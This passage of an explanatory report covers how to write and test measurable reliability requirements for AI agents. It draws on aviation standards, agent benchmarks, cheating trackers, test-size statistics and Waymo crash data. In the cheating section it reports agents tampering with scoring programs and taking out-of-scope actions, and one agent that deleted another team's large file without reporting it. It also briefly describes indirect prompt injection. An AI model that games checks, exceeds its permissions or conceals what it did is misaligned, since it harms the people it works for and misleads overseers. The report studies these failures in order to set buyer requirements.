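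Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would let the government block certain AI models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on a draft by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would cover only the most advanced models and require developers to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Developers could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court.

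The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz has said the talks were about biological or nuclear threats. The negotiators were also still discussing how much power the government should have, and they had not published a text as of 14 September.

The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, this could remove some or all of the reporting and audit duties in California, New York and Illinois. A federal power to stop a catastrophic release would be a much stronger remedy than any of the three states has. But officials need information to know when to use it, and the state laws are designed to produce that information. Replacing those laws without an equivalent federal duty to report could leave officials with less of it.

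Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor the Senate draft would set a reliability requirement for everyday uses, so an insurer would still have to judge for itself whether a model can process claims.

### Governments as buyers

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets reliability requirements for the AI that federal agencies use but doesn't regulate anyone else's. The requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply.

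Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results the agency expects in practice, and assess the likely effects. If the vendor won't share the model or its data, the agency can send the system its own queries and examine the answers. The agency must then keep monitoring the system, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal. If a system doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it.

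This makes the rule binding in a way that Article 15 is not yet. The rule concerns reliability in a particular job, and failure to comply has a clear consequence. But it sets no acceptable failure rate, and the agency that wants the system also judges it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. Small pilots that meet certain conditions are also exempt, which lets agencies gather evidence in stages but could tempt them to keep a weak system in a pilot.

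Australia's technical standard for government AI requires agencies to test the reliability of a system's outputs. The result an agency accepts still has to fit its task. An agency that answers questions about library opening hours can accept more errors than one that decides who receives disability payments.

Public buyers are well placed to make this choice. They know the job, hold records of past cases, and can state in a contract which errors count. An agency that handles benefit claims could test a system on last year's claims, require fewer than one wrong refusal in 1,000, and withhold payment until the vendor shows that the system meets that limit. The general laws have to cover thousands of uses with one phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy", but a contract can set a number for a single use.

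## Can reliability be written as a measurable requirement?

A benefits agency can require fewer than one wrong refusal in 1,000 because its old case files show which refusals were wrong. Many buyers of AI agents have no such files. Counting wrong answers also misses other failures, such as an agent that decides the same case differently each time. Engineers in aviation and heavy industry have put failure rates into their requirements for decades. Their standards explain how to derive these rates but don't give one for software.

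### Failure rates in aviation and industry

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to each potentially catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole aircraft, under the Federal Aviation Administration's system safety guidance, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B. The matching European guidance explains where the figure came from. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted system faults in new designs to cause no more than that, or one serious accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

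Less severe failures may happen more often, with the limit rising a hundredfold at each step down in severity. The limit is about one per 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, which might kill a few people on board, and one per 100,000 hours for a major failure, which significantly adds to the crew's workload.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one scale for equipment that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shut-off valve, and another for equipment that acts more often or continuously.

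| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers choose the level by working back from the harm that people will tolerate. If the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the operator will accept an explosion once in 5,000 years, the valve may fail on one demand in 500, which puts it in SIL 2. Equipment qualifies for SIL 4 if it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues give the limit as one in 100,000, which is the strict end of the band, so a contract that copied their figure would be ten times stricter than the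 standard.

These numbers don't measure how often software fails. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can estimate, but a software error is a design mistake that causes a failure whenever the wrong input arrives. Developers of airliner software usually follow DO-178C, which has five levels, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, which include tracing the code to written requirements and testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Meeting every objective still doesn't give a safety assessor a failure rate to use in a calculation. IEC 61508 similarly calls for stricter development methods at higher levels.

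People who want AI certified "like aircraft" could be asking for either a maximum failure rate or a list of duties for developers. The duties are hard to apply to a language model because nobody can trace its billions of weights to written requirements. So a requirement for an AI agent has to rely more on measured behaviour than one for flight software does.

### The Princeton study's twelve measures

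The Princeton researchers have made a detailed attempt to measure that behaviour. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure each in several ways.

| Dimension | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs of the same task |
| Consistency | Types of action | How often the agent takes each type of action in each run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each run |
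| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and tool use in each run |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rates with and without failing tools |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rates before and after changes to data formats and tool names |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success rates with original and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate |
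| Predictability | Discrimination | The agent's confidence when it succeeds and when it fails |
| Predictability | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result on each task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | The severity of the violations that occur |

The February 2026 version of the study covered 14 models, and the later conference version covers 15, all from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It doesn't include the models those companies released in November.

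The researchers used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks for a general assistant involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and changes to bookings. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness from the model's output. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction. In other runs, the researchers injected faults, such as failed logins and broken tool calls, with 20% probability, or changed the format of dates and data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They also had a language model search the records for broken rules, such as a booking changed without an identity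 check.

Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. From run to run, they chose similar types of action but in different orders, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Most handled faults and reformatted data well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. This is a serious weakness in customer service, where customers phrase the same request in different ways.

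Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their success rate. But they got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures only on τ-bench, and some of the newest models got worse at it on GAIA. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk decide which cases to check.

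Newer models also broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by nearly four percentage points. The researchers also tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another could give different results. Running the models at a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The language model that judged safety can also make mistakes.

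Including the faulty airline tasks made agents look less predictable, because an agent that was confident and right counted as overconfident wherever the answer key was wrong. Anyone who writes a reliability requirement needs to have the test answers checked before arguing about the agent's score.

### Outcome consistency worked by hand

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

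(2p − 1)².

With five runs, an agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on six tasks in ten and always fails on the rest has a 60% success rate and scores 1. An agent that succeeds in three of five runs on every task has the same success rate but scores 0.04.

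The original formula could not distinguish degrees of inconsistency. It compared the variance of an agent's results with the largest variance possible at the same success rate. When results are only pass or fail, the success rate completely determines the variance, so every task with mixed results got the same score, whether the agent passed one run or four. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation. A contract that had already adopted the old formula would have needed an amendment.

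The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but five runs can't split evenly, and its expected score is 0.2. With 50 runs, the expected score falls to 0.02. A consistency threshold therefore means little unless the contract also fixes the number of runs.

A reliability requirement also needs a minimum success rate. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, and if it correctly predicts every failure, it also gets a perfect Brier score. The measures allow this because they were designed to be independent of accuracy.

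Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability ensures reliability only near perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tests, so reliability needs to be measured separately. The formula supports this. At a 90% success rate, the underlying consistency can be anywhere from 0.64, if failures are spread evenly across tasks, to 1, if they are concentrated on particular tasks. At 99.9%, it can't fall below 0.996. A separate limit on inconsistency is therefore useful for an agent that often fails, but nearly redundant for a refund agent that actually errs in fewer than one case in 1,000.

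The safety score is harder to adopt as it stands. It weights low-severity violations at 0.25, medium at 0.5 and high at 1, so four low-severity violations count as much as one high-severity violation. In aviation, the permitted rate for major failures is 10,000 times the rate for catastrophic ones. The researchers partly address this by keeping safety out of their overall average and treating any decline in it as a hard constraint. A buyer would do better to set a separate limit for severe failures, as Utah does by not letting a prescribing app advance if it misses one hard stop.

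### What an average success rate leaves out

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs. If five runs are independent, the agent has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding in all of them and a 99.999% chance of succeeding in at least one. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these three figures.

The right measure depends on the job. A programmer who can generate five drafts and keep one needs only one that works, while an airline that must treat five identical requests alike needs all five to be right. If failures are independent, an agent must succeed in about 97.9% of single runs to get all five right 90% of the time. A 90% success rate in single runs is enough if the agent always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest.

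The most widely quoted measure of progress in agents uses a much lower success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, defines an agent's 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which the agent would probably succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

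An agent that fails half the time isn't fit for unattended work, so a buyer needs the time horizon at a higher success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, quotes GPT-5's horizon as two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success, but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR doesn't give a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

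A rough estimate is still possible, because METR fits a logistic curve relating the odds of success to task length. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two figures puts its 99% horizon at about half a minute. Beyond that, each tenfold cut in the failure rate makes the horizon about 17 times shorter. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, agents would need about 15 months to regain the task length lost to each cut. This is a long extrapolation from one model. If it is roughly right, a strict threshold would delay agents for years on long tasks, and hardly at all on tasks that take a person a few seconds.

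The 50% figure averages over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest, according to METR. A company that could recognise the dependable third in advance could give the agent only those tasks. That requires good discrimination, which the Princeton study found had barely improved on general assistant work.

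METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had measured how long people took on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. Time horizons are a good way to compare models, but a company writing a requirement starts with a known task and wants to limit the failure rate.

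### What a 5% limit on cheating would pass

An agent can also appear to succeed by cheating. It may tamper with the program that scores its work, or reach the stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

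Suppose a buyer refuses any model that cheats in more than 5% of runs.

| Model | Cheating rate | Within a 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Yes, but the margin of error goes up to 7.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | No |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | No |

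At least six models would meet the limit, four from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Every Gemini 4 model would fail, and so would all four open-weight models, whose rates run from 16.6% to 44.1%.

The test is less useful for models whose cheating rate is close to the limit. Faisal reports that it has 25 scenarios and that each variant of a scenario ran five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. If there were exactly 125, a rate of 0.8% would be a single cheating run. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%. The model passes if the limit applies to the measured rate and fails if it applies to the upper end of the interval, so the buyer has to specify which.

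The tracker's figure is also an average over the 25 scenarios. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4% and pass, even though it would be a bad choice for a company whose work resembled that one scenario. A separate limit for each scenario would fail such an agent, but it would need many more runs per scenario to be meaningful.

Other tests give different rates because they use different tasks and definitions of cheating. In its cybersecurity exercises, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any prohibited or out-of-scope action as cheating. The Decoder reports that all five models AISI tested cheated, from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. None would meet a 5% limit, and AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. These results don't contradict Gray Swan's, because AISI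 tested older models on offensive hacking tasks. But if a contract required cheating in fewer than 5% of runs without specifying the test, a vendor could choose the easier one.

A low cheating rate doesn't imply good behaviour in other respects. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models, which fail the 5% limit, were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A buyer whose agent opens emails from strangers might care more about this resistance than about the cheating rate.

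### From single-purpose systems to general models

A reliability requirement is easiest to write for a system with one job and a checkable answer, such as software that looks for tumours on scans. The hospital can list the scanners and types of patient the software covers, and biopsies or later scans can eventually settle most disputed cases. Even here, a single accuracy figure isn't enough, because if one scan in 100 shows a tumour, software that never reports one is 99% accurate. The hospital needs separate limits on missed tumours and false alarms, and may want to apply both to each scanner separately. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act contains no such numbers, but a standard for this one type of product could.

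An agent with defined tasks takes more work, because it can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. A retailer could turn several of the Princeton measures into contract terms for its refund agent, again with invented numbers:

> The agent pays a wrong amount in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. If a customer rewords a request, the decision changes in fewer than 1 in 500 cases. If the payment system fails, the agent retries once and then passes the case to a clerk. The agent can write only to the refund table, and the software blocks any refund above $500.

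The first two terms are failure rates that the retailer can estimate from repeated tests. The third describes what the agent should do in a particular situation, and a tester can check it by making the payment system fail. The last limits what the agent can do, which would have protected Replit's customer better than eleven instructions in capital letters. Such a limit is usually safer than a list of forbidden actions, because nobody can think of every file that an agent shouldn't delete.

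Some parts of the job have no single correct answer. If the agent may offer goodwill refunds, two experienced clerks could reasonably disagree about who deserves one. The retailer could then require the agent to agree with clerks about as often as they agree with each other, which is the comparison Utah expects for prescriptions. But this measures agreement with the clerks, so if they are too generous, an agent that meets the requirement will be too.

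Nobody can define a single failure rate for a general-purpose model, because a failure in legal research isn't comparable to a failure in a poem, and there is no natural mix of tasks to average over. A developer can still commit to limits on particular behaviours that matter in many jobs, such as cheating, inventing sources or changing an answer when the question is reworded. Each limit needs a named test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. But this also means buyers can't check whether the items resemble their own work.

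Limits of this kind can rule out a bad model, but they don't show that a good one is ready for a particular job. In aviation, even when an engine is certified, the aircraft maker must still get the whole aircraft certified. Similarly, a retailer that builds a refund agent on a model with a very low cheating rate would still need a limit on wrong payments that fits its own tools and customers.

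## Can testing show that a failure rate is low enough?

It takes about 3,000 test requests with no wrong payments to show that a system meets the retailer's limit of 1 wrong payment in 1,000 requests. The short calculation behind that number also shows why tests can support some of the reliability levels that people ask of AI but can't come close to supporting others.

### How many trials a claim needs

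Suppose an agent fails on each request with probability p. It gets one request right with probability 1 − p, and n requests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent that fails on 1 in 100 requests has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. A clean run of 300 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. For any other limit p, the tester solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n, which is very close to 3/p when p is small. Conversely, n clean trials give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

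The 95% confidence level means that an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass a test of this length only 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. A buyer who wants 99% confidence needs about 4.6/p trials without a failure.

If the agent fails once during the test, the tester needs enough trials that an agent with the highest acceptable failure rate, p, would have only a 5% chance of failing at most once. That takes about 4.7/p trials, or about 6.3/p if the agent fails twice.

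| Required reliability | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails | Trials if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours | 6.3 billion hours |

If the retailer's agent makes one mistake in its 3,000 requests, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. Two mistakes raise it to about 1 in 480.

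A test that allows no mistakes often fails good agents. An agent that makes one mistake in 3,000 requests on average has a third of the failure rate the retailer allows, yet it has a 63% chance of failing the test. If the retailer instead runs 6,300 requests and allows two mistakes, the same agent passes about 65% of the time, up from 37%. The longer test takes about twice as many requests, but it is no more likely to pass an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit.

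The retailer has to choose the number of trials and permitted failures before it starts. If it plans 3,000 requests, sees one mistake and then extends the test to 4,700, the chance of passing an agent at the limit rises from 5% to nearly 8%. If the vendor can retake the test, an agent at the limit has a 40% chance of finishing at least one of ten attempts without a mistake, so a contract should count every attempt.

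Each limit also needs its own sample. If the retailer wants the same assurance for each of ten countries, it needs 3,000 requests from each country, all without a failure.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the trials as independent. Suppose the retailer writes 100 requests and runs each one 30 times. If the agent handles each request the same way every time, the 3,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 100 runs, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.1%. Repeating requests can show whether the agent is consistent, but it doesn't replace testing the agent on new ones.

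The test requests must also resemble those customers will send. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

The agent also has to stay the same. A repair usually helps, but it can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time. Strictly, the count starts again at zero after every change to the model, the instructions or the tools. The retailer can easily rerun its old requests, but if the developer has already studied the agent's mistakes on them, success on the rerun is only weak evidence that the agent will handle new requests correctly.

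Finally, a test can count only the failures that someone notices. If the clerks who check the payments catch only 80% of the wrong ones, 3,000 apparently clean requests show a failure rate below 1 in 800, not 1 in 1,000. False alarms inflate the count instead. A checker that wrongly flags one in 500 correct payments would report about six false failures in the test, and a person would have to examine each one.

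In the early 1990s, the length of a feasible test limited what engineers could claim. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that faster computers had since eased this limit by making more simulated tests feasible. Engineers then had more reason to worry about whether the simulated setting and the program that checked the results were trustworthy. The same applies when one language model grades another's work. A million automatic trials can't support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 if the grader overlooks the kind of failure that matters.

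### One failure in a billion hours

The last row of the table corresponds to about 340,000 years of continuous running. Butler and Finelli worked through a similar case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their flight system was allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, between failures. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but they thought the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

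They also asked whether a developer could save time by recording how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, then extending the trend. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level. But the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

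Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less.

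They reached a similar limit with a different argument. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure. They calculated that the chance of it running another t hours without a failure is one half. To say that a program will probably run for a billion hours without failing, the observer must already have watched it do so for that long. A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If a development method has produced ten satisfactory systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that the next system will be unsatisfactory is still 1 in 12.

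Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing could show that it meets the flight standard. They didn't think this would help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. A refund agent is much closer to the exception, since it handles separate requests and a company can run thousands of copies at once. For such an agent, the number of realistic cases and the cost of checking them matter more than testing time.

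Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, though engineers often cite their work as if they had. How much a test can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. If nobody can demonstrate that a system meets a requirement, they wrote, society can refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly lower the requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level while recognising that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

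### Driverless cars before and after release

Driverless cars are the best-known case in which testing couldn't show in advance that a system met a reliability requirement. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to American drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

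| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to match it | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The third column is the 3/p rule applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and a single death in that time would invalidate the result. The last column is more realistic because it allows for failures. It lists the miles needed for a car that really is 20% safer to have an 80% chance of showing it. For deaths, the same hundred cars would need about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't show their cars were safe by test driving them before release, and suggested pilot studies and rules designed to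 change as evidence came in.

Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost the distance in the table's first row. The company, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
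|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo counts its crashes from reports that the federal government requires. The figures for human drivers come from police records for similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts the count of injury crashes for the roughly one-third that nobody reports to the police. It can't adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities has much snow.

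The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, made an independent comparison by a different method. Companies must report even trivial contacts that human drivers ignore, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read each incident report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The judgements were subjective, but two studies with different weaknesses both found a large difference.

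The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. The gap is so wide that proving it took far fewer miles than proving a 20% improvement would have. Results for particular kinds of crash are less certain. In Waymo's own data, the cars had nine head-on crashes that opened an airbag against an expected 13, which is not a statistically significant difference. Teoh and colleagues counted only three crashes with cyclists, which is compatible with anything from a 62% lower rate to one nearly four times as high.

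A lower rate of fatal crashes is even harder to show. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one over that distance. Cars no safer than human drivers would therefore have had none about a third of the time. At the same rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, so Waymo could show a lower rate only if its cars had been involved in at most one. The 95% reduction doesn't establish a lower rate of fatal crashes, because it covers deaths and serious injuries together and is based on about three Waymo crashes.

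An average driver is also a modest standard, since the human figures include people who were drunk or looking at their phones. The miles were driven with many versions of Waymo's software, so they are better evidence of how the service has performed than of how its next update will perform. Teoh and colleagues couldn't extend the comparison to other companies because only Waymo published the mileage they needed.

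Nearly all of this evidence came from real use as Waymo gradually expanded its service, much as Kalra and Paddock had recommended. Its driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Waymo uses the crash data to check safety after release, and uses other methods to decide beforehand whether a version is ready.

### Using what is already known about a system

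A retailer may have good reasons to trust its agent before the first trial. For example, ordinary software may calculate the refund, so that the agent can only approve or refuse it. Bayesian inference combines what people believed before the test with the test results. Its weakness is that two experts who start with different beliefs can reach different conclusions from the same test.

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem by asking the experts for only one number and assuming the worst about everything else. Let θ be their confidence, before testing, that the system practically never makes the error in question. The retailer wants to know whether the failure rate is below a limit p. In the worst case, if the experts are wrong, the true rate is only just above p, since a slightly bad agent is the hardest to catch. After n clean trials, the probability that the agent meets the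 limit is then at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a final probability of 95%, experts who start out 90% sure need about 750 clean trials. Those who start out 80% sure need about 1,560. Those who start out 50% sure need about 2,940, so the method saves them almost no trials compared with the usual 3,000.

The saving depends entirely on whether θ is justified. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is evidence that a program has no faults, which is the kind of belief this formula needs, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. But they also complain that the software industry has collected little data on how often its good practices succeed. Their 1993 calculation shows how much a strong claim can depend on the starting belief. Someone who needs a typical time to failure of a million hours but tests for only 1,000 must practically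 believe in the million hours before testing starts.

For an AI agent, high starting confidence is reasonable for a fixed barrier, such as software that blocks refunds above $500. It is hard to justify for the language model's own judgement, because language models sometimes make mistakes on easy tasks. One observed failure also refutes the belief that the error practically never happens, and the retailer then needs the larger samples in the table.

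### Predicting rare failures from graded scores

A pass-or-fail test discards a lot of information because it gives the same result for an agent that nearly made a mistake as for one that was never close. Hydrologists avoid this when they estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They measure the highest water level each year and extend the pattern to levels that nobody has seen.

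Jones and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to AI in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model gives a specified bad answer, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add questions, and extend the trend to the much larger number of questions that users will ask.

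Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest probability of a question producing the bad answer is 1 in a million among ten questions, 1 in 100,000 among 100 questions, and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 questions. An ordinary test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly find nothing wrong. But if the trend continues, a set of 100,000 questions will include one that produces the bad answer one time in 100. Jones and colleagues could forecast several kinds of bad behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

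This assumes that the trend holds beyond the data and that users ask the same sort of questions as the testers. Littlewood and Strigini gave a reason to doubt such assumptions for conventional software, whose failures come from particular, unexpected combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. A program can work on one input and crash on the next, without any sign like the sagging of a bridge before it collapses. Language models fit the method better because they assign probabilities to their answers, and a bad answer can become gradually more likely. An agent can fail in both ways. Its model may become gradually more likely to issue a wrong refund, and a renamed database column can cause one without warning.

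The score must also measure the right thing. A model's probability of producing a particular forbidden sentence is easy to calculate, but the probability that an agent will lose a customer's money after 40 steps is not. Other statistical methods make their own assumptions about scores. For example, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certificates that rely on a normal distribution. A forecast based on the trend in scores is very useful for finding a hidden problem before release, but it is weaker evidence that no problem exists, because a failure with a different cause may not affect the trend.

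### What a realistic budget can show

The cost of a test depends mostly on who or what checks the results. The table below uses three invented prices per trial, including the check: $0.10 when a program can recognise a failure, $5 when a clerk spends a few minutes on it, and $200 when an expert has to review a long piece of work. The table assumes that every trial succeeds.

| Required reliability | Program checks | Clerk checks | Expert checks |
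|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $30 | $1,500 | $60,000 |
| 99.9% | $300 | $15,000 | $600,000 |
| 99.99% | $3,000 | $150,000 | $6 million |
| 99.999% | $30,000 | $1.5 million | $60 million |

For short tasks with checkable answers, a company can afford to test for 99.9% reliability before release, and often for 99.99%. A 99.9% requirement is therefore reasonable for something like a refund agent. A small pilot, such as Utah's prescribing trials with a few hundred cases, can't provide enough evidence alone, but stored past cases often can. For long tasks that need expert review, testing for 99% is already expensive, and most buyers can't afford to test for 99.9%.

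Many companies can therefore test for the lower end of the Princeton researchers' range for unattended work in critical areas (99.9% to 99.999%), but few can test for the upper end. Even a company that can afford the upper-end tests may not have enough realistic cases. A retailer that receives 1,000 refund requests a day needs 300 days to collect 300,000 of them, and by then it will probably have changed the model. It would do better to require 99.9% and rely on its cap on refunds to limit the loss from each of the rare mistakes.

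Testing cannot show that a continuously running system fails no more than once per billion hours, whatever the budget. A developer who claims that rate for an AI system must be relying on something other than tests, and a regulator should ask to see it.

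## What proofs, robustness certificates and safety cases add to testing

Besides counting failures in tests, a developer can sometimes prove that a failure is impossible over a whole range of inputs, or estimate a failure rate from how close the system comes to making mistakes. It can also combine several kinds of evidence in a written argument called a safety case. These methods can support claims that testing alone can't, but they rely on assumptions that somebody has to check.

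### Proofs about neural networks

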